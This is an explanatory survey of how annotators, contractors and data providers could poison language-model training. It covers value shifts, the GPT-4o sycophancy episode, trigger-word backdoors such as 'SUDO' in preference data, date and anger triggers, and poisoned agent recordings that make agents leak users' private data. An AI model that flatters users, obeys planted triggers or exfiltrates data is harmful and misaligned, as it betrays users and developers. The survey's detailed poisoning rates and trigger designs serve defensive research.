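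These shifts are modest, considering that each copy learned from only one group. One reason is that people within a group disagree a great deal. Raters in the same group scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for agreement on toxicity, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) offers another reason, finding that people's demographics had little influence on their ratings. It cites an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which attitudes tied directly to the task mattered more. A vendor could therefore recruit a workforce that mirrors the population by age, sex and race but still leans heavily to one side on the question being rated.

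Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, found much larger effects with simulated raters. Each simulated rater was a Democrat or a Republican who preferred the model's candidate answer that was most popular in their party, according to American opinion surveys, and rejected the least popular. They trained two copies of the same model with DPO, using the same 500 questions and candidate answers. One copy's raters were 90 percent Democrats, and the other's were 90 percent Republicans.

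They then asked both copies of each model 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. The two copies chose different answers on 41 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, and 12 percent for Mistral-7B. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with each model, and in all fifteen runs the copy with Democratic raters gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. They did not train pairs of copies on identical audiences, so random variation in training may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't easily explain why the difference went in the same political direction every time.

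The lean also spread to other subjects in some models. When Törnberg and colleagues removed every question on a broad topic, such as foreign policy, from the training data, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34 to 40 percent of questions about the missing topics, depending on the prompt's wording. Mistral's lean carried over mainly to economic questions, and GPT-OSS's lean had no consistent direction. A developer who audits only the labels about immigration could miss a lean that came from labels about taxes, at least in a model like Qwen.

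The 12 to 41 percent figures count changed answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3 to 5 points that Ali and colleagues measured. But the design of the simulated raters probably explains much of the contrast. They never got tired, never strayed from their party's view and faced questions chosen for partisan disagreement. Real partisans are far less consistent, but a coordinated group, or one annotator with a fixed aim, could match the simulated raters' consistency on one topic. Deliberate tampering may therefore shift a model more per label than honest bias does, even when both favor the same side.

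### Whether a small minority is enough

The case that a small minority of annotators can change a model's values has four premises:

1. Some comparisons turn on a value, and honest annotators are close to evenly split on them.
2. The minority can supply a noticeable share of those particular labels.
3. The rest of the data doesn't cancel the lean that they introduce.
4. Training carries the lean through to the finished model's answers.

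Annotators often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' data, raters differed at least slightly on 85 percent of the answers, though slight differences are easy on a five-point scale. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an agreement rate of 63 percent among Anthropic's annotators. If every comparison divided annotators in the same proportion, the split would be about 75 to 25. More likely, the rate is an average over some comparisons with an obvious choice and others where annotators split almost evenly.

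But in most pairs in two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, according to *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary dataset of 100,000 pairs may therefore contain fewer than 2,000 politically slanted ones. If it had only a few dozen, they would teach the model less, but the minority would need only a few labels to make up 5 percent of them.

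Getting that 5 percent of the slanted pairs is the hardest part for a lone annotator. If the vendor assigns tasks at random, someone who completes 100 of the 100,000 comparisons will see about two slanted pairs and change about one label. That moves the preference rate to 50.05 percent and the model to 50.5 percent, compared with 73 percent in the example. Under random assignment, a group would have to do 5 percent of all the work to reach 5 percent of the slanted pairs. A smaller group would have to concentrate on those pairs, which it could do by picking tasks by topic, covering a language that few others speak, or writing its own prompts.

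Collecting several labels per pair makes this tampering harder. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, the majority decides, and on 100 pairs one of the three belongs to the group. The group's answer wins unless both honest annotators vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time. The group changes 25 outcomes instead of 50, and the model's share reaches 62 percent instead of 73. The developer pays three times as much for labels, and the model is still biased, though less so.

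The most common objection to the whole case is that other data will dilute a few bad labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with an attacker much weaker than a contractor, a user who can only type prompts and rate the replies. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a true claim or a false one depending on the result, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false claim comes up. The researchers mixed ratings like these with ordinary feedback and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

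One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, the model chose the false claim in a two-way test 51 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. That rose to 65 percent when the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false version 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent, after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on unrelated subjects doesn't cancel the attack because it pushes the model in unrelated directions.

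The results were much weaker in other settings. When the model had to answer in its own words, it returned to its original claims about the animal and the news in most configurations. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, it repeated the false content only 16 percent of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to instill, appearing in 60 percent of open-ended answers with just 200 poisoned examples. The main experiments used a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO instead, the model chose the false claim in about 11 percent of two-way tests. Also, no honest rater gave feedback on wags, whereas in the worked example, 1,900 honest labels on slant oppose the group's 100.

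Dilution does work when the other data covers the same subject. Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced partisan raters with raters drawn from the general public, in single runs on a very small model. The two copies disagreed on 31.9 percent of new questions when all the raters were partisan, 16.9 percent when half came from the public, and 3.8 percent when all did. Adding more partisan raters on the same questions, from 10 to 50 simulated raters per question, raised disagreement from 20.6 to 32.9 percent. A developer worried about a particular subject would do better to buy extra labels on that subject from a different source than to enlarge the whole dataset.

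The penalty for moving away from the starting model could still stop a lean in the labels from reaching the finished model at all. The best evidence on this comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who had a model write 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides on topics such as immigration, then labeled the same side as better in every pair. That is a far stronger signal than any minority of labelers could produce. Reinforcement learning with a penalty moved the model's position on immigration by only 0 to 2 percentage points, and by more when they weakened the penalty. DPO on the same labels raised support for immigration by 53 points when the labels favored it, but moved the model only partway when they opposed it, because the model already leaned toward support.

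The penalty therefore protects the model, but how much depends on the developer's settings. Developers choose those settings to get a useful model, and a setting that protects a model from bad labels also stops it from learning much from good ones. Other training settings also matter a lot. When Törnberg and colleagues kept the same labels and the same β of 0.1 but used a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the two copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions.

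In DPO, β can have the opposite effect from the one in the worked example. Bhatia and colleagues found that a smaller β reduced the shift in values, and in the analysis by Yang and colleagues a smaller β weakens the effect of each flip. The formula behind the 73 percent describes where training would eventually end up. In DPO, β also scales the push from each label, so a smaller β probably moves the end point further away but slows the model's movement toward it. In a short training run, the slower movement may matter more.

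### Demonstrations or preferences

The model's starting point for preference training might matter more than the labels annotators provide afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues tracked four base models through both stages of post-training, using 550 questions on 11 contested topics and classifying each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models imitate demonstrations, and it came early. Within the first tenth of training, a Llama model trained on real conversations between users and an older version of ChatGPT became more neutral on immigration by 38 percentage points. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became more supportive by 15 points. Nobody had designed either dataset to teach a political position, but 72 percent of the relevant items in the ChatGPT conversations were neutral,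 and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The researchers report that preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed little, but some of their results show larger shifts. On climate change, for example, reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 27. These changes are smaller than the largest ones from demonstrations, but still big enough to matter to a developer.

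A comparison of much larger models suggests the same thing. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The versions were remarkably similar on measures such as refusing harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and choosing well in ethical dilemmas. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they caution against applying it to other families of models. Results on refusing harmful requests also may not carry over to political opinions.

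Writing demonstrations looks like a better way for a contractor to change a model's values than labeling preferences. Labels can still matter, because the weak effect of ordinary preference data seems to come largely from pairs in which both answers take the same position. An annotator who only marks the better answer can't change those pairs, but one who also writes the prompts can ask questions likely to draw opposing answers, and a vendor's project manager can ask hundreds of people to do so.

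On this evidence, a coordinated minority could plausibly shift a model's position on a narrow, evenly contested subject if it can concentrate its labels there and the developer trains with a weak penalty. It looks much harder to change a model's general outlook with a small share of labels, and the experiments so far haven't shown this on anything like a commercial model.

### The developer's instructions and the annotators' views

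Developers choose the values they want a model to have rather than leaving the choice to raters. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company starts from those principles and uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. A labeling guide plays a similar role for paid annotators. If it tells them to mark down flattery, those who follow it will do so even if they enjoy being flattered, and their labels will reflect the developer's values.

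Annotators' own views affect their labels where the guide is vague or silent, and no guide can cover every contested question. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further, arguing that even carefully chosen and instructed annotators inevitably bring their own perspectives. The instructions will probably determine the behavior they name, leaving annotators to determine much of the rest, such as which side sounds more reasonable in a dispute the guide doesn't mention. Annotators will probably have the most influence on subjects the developer didn't think of, which the developer is also least likely to test in the finished model.

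Raters' preferences can also prevail when the developer has a clear view of its own. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, in ways it hadn't intended. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal. None of those users was trying to tamper with the model, but they liked agreeable answers, and the balance of rewards let that preference override what OpenAI wanted.

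Some of a model's values come from neither the developer nor the annotators. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that all the open-source reward models it examined leaned left. Most reward models trained for the study on truthfulness data, with explicitly political content removed, also leaned left. Larger models usually leaned further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of reward models' biases to the text used to pretrain the underlying model, before any annotator was involved. Ordinary quirks in the labels also contribute. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that some superficial features were noticeably more or less common in the answers people chose than in those they rejected, so a reward model could learn to rely on those features. A slanted model is therefore poor evidence of slanted annotators,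 let alone of tampering. A better test would be to train the same starting model with and without a vendor's labels and compare the results.

The developer also decides how much a minority's views count when it combines labels. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced a model's toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority's verdict. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed worked worst. This is a good reason to keep dissenting ratings, but a developer that gives dissenters more weight also gives more weight to anyone posing as one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examined two training methods for people with diverse preferences and proved that neither is safe against annotators who misreport their views. In the worst case, a single annotator can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily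 bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that annotator, cares about.

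## Hidden triggers planted through preference labels

A developer can find a slant in a model by asking enough questions about the right subject. If the model favors one party in a tenth of its answers about taxes, a hundred questions about taxes will turn up about ten slanted answers. This doesn't work for a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains its trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to type it, so even a million test questions may not reveal the backdoor.

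Honest labels also don't dilute a backdoor the way they dilute a general slant, because honest annotators never label prompts that contain an invented trigger word. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can learn one ranking for ordinary prompts and the reverse for prompts with the trigger.

### A trigger word in Anthropic's harmlessness data

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is an annotator hired to help make a chatbot harmless. Annotators write prompts that might provoke a bad answer, read two answers from a model that has had no safety training, and mark the less harmful one. The attacker adds a secret word to the end of some prompts and marks the more harmful answer instead. The word is "SUDO", after the command that gives a computer user administrator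 powers, and the aim is that anyone who adds it to any request will get an answer the chatbot should have refused to give.

This is close to how Anthropic collected the public dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. For each comparison, one annotator both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. The harmlessness part has about 42,500 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by picking some of these at random, adding the trigger to the prompt and flipping the label.

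They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 new comparisons, counting how often it gave the safer answer the higher score. Guessing would give 50 percent. These are the results for the smaller version:

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
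|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Averaged over both model sizes, poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy with the trigger from about 75 percent to about 44 percent. That is below chance, so the model slightly favored the harmful answer. With 5 to 10 percent of the data poisoned, accuracy fell to roughly 27 percent, about what a complete reversal of the model's normal judgment would score. Without the trigger, accuracy at both sizes stayed within two points of the clean model's, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary comparisons would see nothing wrong.

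The attacker didn't need much skill, because choosing conversations at random worked about as well as choosing the most harmful ones or only those about murder. Six other triggers also worked, including a single dollar sign.

### Why the backdoor often fails to reach the chatbot

A backdoor in a reward model does not always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned reward models to train chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave the chatbots 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. The backdoor carried over only when they had poisoned at least 5 percent of the data, about ten times the share needed to mislead the reward model.

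One test prompt asked how to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene. When 4 percent of the preference data was poisoned, the 13-billion-parameter chatbot refused even with the trigger added. At 5 percent, adding the trigger made it agree that the plan was a good way to frame the mayor, but it still refused without the trigger.

The attacker has much less control during reinforcement learning. The experiment reused the same attacker-written prompts, but the language model now writes the answers and the reward model scores them. The reward model can't reward a harmful answer until the language model writes one, which earlier training has made unlikely.

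Suppose the language model gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt once in 1,000 tries, and training uses each prompt once, with one answer each. With 212 triggered prompts, the model has only a 19 percent chance of writing even one harmful answer for the reward model to score. With 2,127, or 5 percent of the dataset, the chance is 88 percent, but the model would still write only about two harmful answers on average.

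The penalty for moving away from the starting model is another obstacle for the attacker. If the harmful answer leads by 1.5 in score and β is 1, an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 tries would come up only about once in 220, even at the mathematical optimum. For it to come up half the time, the lead divided by β would have to reach about 6.9. The attacker therefore needs many triggered prompts and a reward model that strongly favors the harmful answer, and poisoning more data provides both. Rando and Tramèr offer a further explanation, which is that honest annotators disagree so often that the training process has to tolerate many wrong labels, and it may tolerate malicious ones for the same reason.

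Later experiments support the idea that the language model must first be able to write the bad answer. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees. Instead of using PPO, they had the model write 32 answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model liked best, and did this three times. The attack worked whenever the model wrote the wanted kind of answer more than 5.3 percent of the time before this stage. With one exception, it failed when the reward model preferred the attacker's answers to good ordinary ones less than 82.8 percent of the time.

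Sanderson and colleagues tested attackers who poison separate stages of training. When they planted a backdoor in the demonstrations, PPO with a clean reward model reduced its success to nearly zero. Poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's comparisons after clean fine-tuning also failed. The attack worked when they did both, because the poisoned demonstrations had taught the model what to write after the trigger and the poisoned reward model then rewarded it for doing so.

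This result casts some doubt on a footnote in Rando and Tramèr's paper. For simplicity, they poisoned the fine-tuning data as well as the comparisons, and they wrote that the attack works with only the comparisons poisoned. It didn't work for Sanderson and colleagues, at least at poisoning rates up to 5 percent on the small model where they tried the full range of combinations.

### Changing the training method and the attacker

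Other researchers have since varied how the model learns and what the attacker can change. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack in which the attacker can only flip labels. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trigger-word attack on models trained with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a reward model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 open models under the same set of attacks. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the user's anger as the trigger instead of a word.

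| Experiment | Training method | What the attacker can do | Share of comparisons poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then PPO | Write prompts and label the answers | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the chatbot | Harmful answers to almost any request with the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues (RankPoison) | Reward model, then PPO | Flip labels only, choosing from the whole dataset | 5% | Answers 24% longer than normal to questions with "How", and 14% longer to others |
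| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, then repeated fine-tuning on the best of 32 answers | Write whole comparisons, including the answers | 1% of one dataset, 4.6% of another | Success in 18 of 24 cases, with no trigger needed |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Add a trigger to prompts and flip labels | 0.5% if carefully chosen, 4–5% if random | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
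| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Add a trigger and rewrite the preferred answer | 3% | Mentions of a chosen name or topic rise by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| Dutta and colleagues | DPO, with some tests of PPO | Add angry sentences to violent prompts and flip labels | 1% and 10% | With DPO, harmful answers to 72% and 86% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry wording, on the largest model |
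| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then DPO or PPO | Add a trigger phrase and flip labels | 2% for DPO; 5% for PPO, which worked only with poisoned fine-tuning data as well | Harmful answers to triggered requests |

The attack in Best-of-Venom fits the definition of a backdoor only loosely, because it has no trigger. In the most successful cases, the model mentioned the attacker's chosen subject in at least 95 percent of its answers, whatever the question, and users would quickly notice this.

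Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data is enough to compromise DPO, while PPO needs at least 4 percent. But the 0.5 percent figure assumes an attacker who first trains a model on the clean dataset and uses it to find the most influential comparisons. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and on Llama 2, after five passes through the data, poisoning this selected 0.5 percent gave an average of 3.42. Poisoning a random 0.5 percent gave 2.26, no higher than poisoning 0.1 percent, and a random 4 percent gave 3.43. An annotator couldn't select comparisons this way. A data engineer at a vendor might try it with an open model as a stand-in, but the best comparisons to flip differ from one model to another. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22 percent of their most influential comparisons, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

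Sanderson and colleagues ran a fairer test, choosing the comparisons to poison at random for both methods. On their smallest model, poisoning 2 percent was enough for complete success with DPO, while 5 percent was not enough with PPO. Dutta and colleagues also found PPO somewhat harder to attack. DPO therefore seems more vulnerable, though for an ordinary annotator the difference is probably much less than eightfold. One likely reason is that DPO trains directly on the harmful answer in the comparison, whereas PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only after the model writes one.

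Even with DPO, a model can learn the attacker's preference without reliably acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on data that was 10 percent poisoned. Both learned to favor the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned comparisons, but they produced such answers much less reliably when responding to new prompts.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made DPO easier to poison, the opposite of what Bhatia and colleagues found for shifts in values. Pathmanathan's team trained for up to five passes over the data, and the poisoning grew with each pass. The results may differ because their models got closer to the end point of training, where a small β magnifies the effect of the labels.

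Triggers also let an attacker corrupt much less data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without a trigger to try to make the model generally harmful, they needed to flip about 25 percent of the data, even when they chose carefully which labels to flip. Unlike a backdoor, an attack without a trigger has to outweigh all the unaltered labels.

### How much poison, and which trigger

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted a curve to how often the model mentioned the chosen name. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the fit was:

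ln(frequency) = 143 × (poisoned share) − 7.41

At least for this model, their formula suggests that small amounts of poison have little effect, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can have a substantial one. The formula predicts that Tesla comes up in 0.06 percent of answers with no poison, 0.07 percent at 0.1 percent poisoned, 0.25 percent at 1 percent, 4 percent at 3 percent, and 77 percent at 5 percent. The effect grows exponentially, so most of the increase comes near the top of the range. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar jump between 4 and 5 percent.

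The choice of trigger mattered as much as the amount of poisoned data. The main experiments used an everyday question, "What do you think?", which raised Llama 3's mentions of Tesla by about 6 points. The increase was 97 points with "SUDO" as the trigger and 7 with "please". Odd triggers work best because they appear nowhere else in the data, but reviewers are also most likely to notice them.

Rewording a trigger usually weakens it a lot. In a different attack by Fu and colleagues, the trigger "What do you think?" lowered Llama 3's helpfulness score by 48 points, while six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19. A tester who guessed roughly the right phrase might therefore see a small drop and dismiss it.

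A date can also serve as a trigger. Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt, with 2022 or 2023 in the clean data and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3 percent. Llama 3 scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated from 2020 to 2023 and 27 on those dated 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in training, it scored 28 and 32. A model like this could pass every test before release and then get worse on a certain date without anyone typing a secret word. An annotator couldn't put a year in every prompt, though, so this design suits someone who controls the whole dataset.

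Dutta and colleagues looked for a trigger that ordinary users would set off. They used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 5,000 angry messages, added a varied selection of them to violent requests and flipped the labels. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest model they tested (8 billion parameters) gave harmful answers to 72 percent of violent requests that came with angry wording it had never seen. A model poisoned with "SUDO" instead did so 48 percent of the time.

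The 48 percent matters because the "SUDO" model hadn't been trained to respond to anger, so a good part of the 72 percent may come from weak safety training rather than the attack. The 8-billion-parameter model also gave harmful answers to about 24 percent of normal inputs, which may help explain why Dutta and colleagues got strong results using PPO with 1 percent poisoning, while Rando and Tramèr needed 5 percent. The poison went into the fine-tuning data too, which gives the attack the head start that Sanderson and colleagues found so important.

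### Which attacker resembles a real annotator

Some annotators, such as those on OpenAI's Project Lily who rate replies to real users' conversations, can only label and can't add a trigger to the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that this is usual. Their RankPoison attack showed that such an annotator can still plant a hidden trigger by using something that already occurs in prompts. They chose questions with the word "How" and flipped labels to favor longer answers, which take more compute to generate.

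The backdoor was imprecise. Answers to "How" questions became 24 percent longer, from about 65 tokens to 81, but other answers also became 14 percent longer. The share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, so ordinary safety tests would have a fair chance of detecting the change. The attacker also needed to choose from the whole dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and flipping labels at random among suitable pairs worked much less well. A lone annotator working through a queue of tasks can't see the whole dataset and doesn't label that many comparisons.

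Red-team annotators are a much better match for Rando and Tramèr's attacker, since they write the prompts and judge the answers. The developer also asks them for harmful prompts and expects harmful answers, so a reviewer can't find the poison by searching for offensive text. Rando and Tramèr point out that developers could simply have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would force an attacker to recruit an accomplice or get lucky with the assignment of tasks. Anthropic hadn't tried this because it was satisfied with the results from single annotators.

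The attacker in Best-of-Venom writes the answers to the prompts as well as the labels, and so is closer to an expert contractor or someone inside the vendor. The same is true of the PoisonBench attacks in which the attacker rewrites the preferred answer to mention Tesla or Starbucks. These attackers can put the behavior they want into the training data word for word, so it makes sense that they can do more with a small share of it.

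### How far the experiments carry over to commercial models

All of these experiments used small models. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and the most recent work uses models with 8 billion or fewer. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack in one family and harder in another, so there is no reliable trend to extrapolate to commercial models, which are far larger.

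Much of the work also relies on public comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, on which annotators often disagreed. Commercial datasets may be cleaner and are probably bigger. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, bigger datasets give more protection, because 5 percent of a million comparisons is 50,000. Two findings suggest that attackers do need a fixed share. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data that was 3 percent poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 percent, even though the model saw more triggered prompts. Yang and colleagues cite a proof, for a simplified form of DPO, that an attacker who adds new comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. Experiments with poisoned demonstrations suggest instead that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of examples.

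The researchers edited a finished dataset and assumed that nobody checked it, rather than testing the attack on a working annotation project. The attack could be harder in practice, because 2,100 prompts ending in the same strange word would have to get past reviewers and, at five minutes each, would take one person about 175 hours. But a real attacker could also do better than the simulation by writing prompts suited to the model under attack and learning from its answers, which Rando and Tramèr couldn't simulate with an old dataset.

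The most serious objection to this threat is probably that developers no longer rely on one training method. They may combine demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning against rubrics or automatic tests, with data from several sources. Sanderson and colleagues found that one clean stage of preference training after a poisoned stage was enough to bring the backdoor's success close to zero. But the backdoor seemed to be dormant, not gone. When they poisoned only 0.5 percent of the demonstrations that teach refusal, or about 23 examples, and also poisoned up to 1 percent of the comparisons for DPO, success returned to nearly 100 percent. Developers buy both kinds of data from the same few vendors, so one person with enough access could poison both stages.

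Developers can also make preference training less sensitive to bad labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes dropping the comparisons that most influence the model, or giving them less weight. Dropping them helps most against an attacker who targets those comparisons. It would probably help less against random flips, the only kind a typical annotator could make.

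Attackers can still tamper with training data when automatic rules replace human preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues left reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards out of their experiments because it uses no preference data to poison. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports an attack on this kind of training in which a small amount of malicious data was enough to plant a trigger that bypassed the model's safety training.

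## Demonstrations and red-team data, where the contractor writes the text

Several attempts to plant a backdoor through preference labels failed because the language model rarely produced the answer that the attacker wanted to reward. A contractor who writes demonstrations avoids this problem by writing the answer themselves, and supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce each word of it.

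Suppose a contractor wants a chatbot to recommend an invented law firm, Harrow & Pike, to anyone facing eviction. A contractor who writes demonstrations can put the name into the ideal answer, whereas one who only compares answers can do nothing until the model happens to mention the firm, which it almost certainly won't. Fine-tuning then raises the score of each word in the demonstration in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word beforehand, so the words the model least expected get the largest increase. The factor is 0.1 for an ordinary word that the model gave a 90 percent probability, and almost 1 for "Harrow", which might have had a probability of one in a million.

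A label that picks the better of two answers also carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show what made the chosen answer better. A 300-word demonstration specifies the wanted behavior far more precisely, but the tampering is easier to see. If the demonstration recommends a particular law firm, anyone who opens the dataset can read the firm's name, whereas a wrong label on two similar answers looks like a matter of taste.

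### How many poisoned examples it takes

The evidence on preference labels suggested that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of examples is enough when the attacker writes the text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

The researchers began with pretraining and built 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. The attack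 failed with 100 documents.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a contractor's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on three kinds of example: harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a three-word trigger and came with full answers. They varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole dataset, from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

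success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker who wants the backdoor to work half the time needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula is a rough fit, and its predicted success rate can't exceed 86 percent. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it.

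They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. On the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

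One hundred examples in 100,000 is 0.1 percent, which is what one annotator among a thousand would write if the work were divided evenly. Writing 100 short red-team items at five minutes each takes about eight hours. Writing 100 expert tasks at three and a half hours each takes about nine weeks of full-time work, and the annotator would have to poison every one and get them all past reviewers.

Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this attack is less well studied. Their design also helped the attacker, because they always used as many refusals as poisoned examples and the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests on other subjects. A real safety dataset might contain thousands of refusals for every poisoned example, and these experiments don't show whether the same small number of poisoned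 examples would still be enough.

Further training could also weaken the backdoors. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. In the German experiment, 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, cut the rate to below 30 percent. But a developer could write corrective examples only after finding out what the backdoor did.

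### Recorded runs for AI agents

Developers also use recordings of completed tasks to train agents, which work by clicking through websites or calling software tools. Each recording lists what the agent saw and did at every step. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies some of these recordings. The attacker adds an innocent-looking phrase to something the agent reads, followed by a step in which the agent sends the user's private information to an outside server.

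One experiment used about 4,000 recordings of customer service for a simulated online shop. With 40 poisoned recordings, the trained agent never leaked anything. With 80, it leaked data in 1 percent of tasks containing the trigger, and with 100, in 97 percent. A second experiment used 45,000 recorded steps of web browsing. The attack had no effect with fewer than 225 poisoned steps and worked 99 percent of the time with 454. Both experiments kept the amount of clean data fixed, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered.

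The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the poisoning. This is true only when the harmful behavior is compatible with the task. When the researchers instead taught an agent to go to the attacker's website, it did so 69 percent of the time but completed only 5 percent of its tasks.

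Further training didn't necessarily remove the poisoned behavior. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned customer service agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Its success rate rose from 35 to 45 percent, but it still leaked data in more than 99 percent of triggered tasks. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the reward would not have penalized a leak if it had.

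With 5 percent of the web data poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger phrase worked 98 percent of the time, while a random string of about the same length worked 8 percent of the time. With preference data, by contrast, Fu and colleagues found that odd triggers such as "SUDO" worked best.

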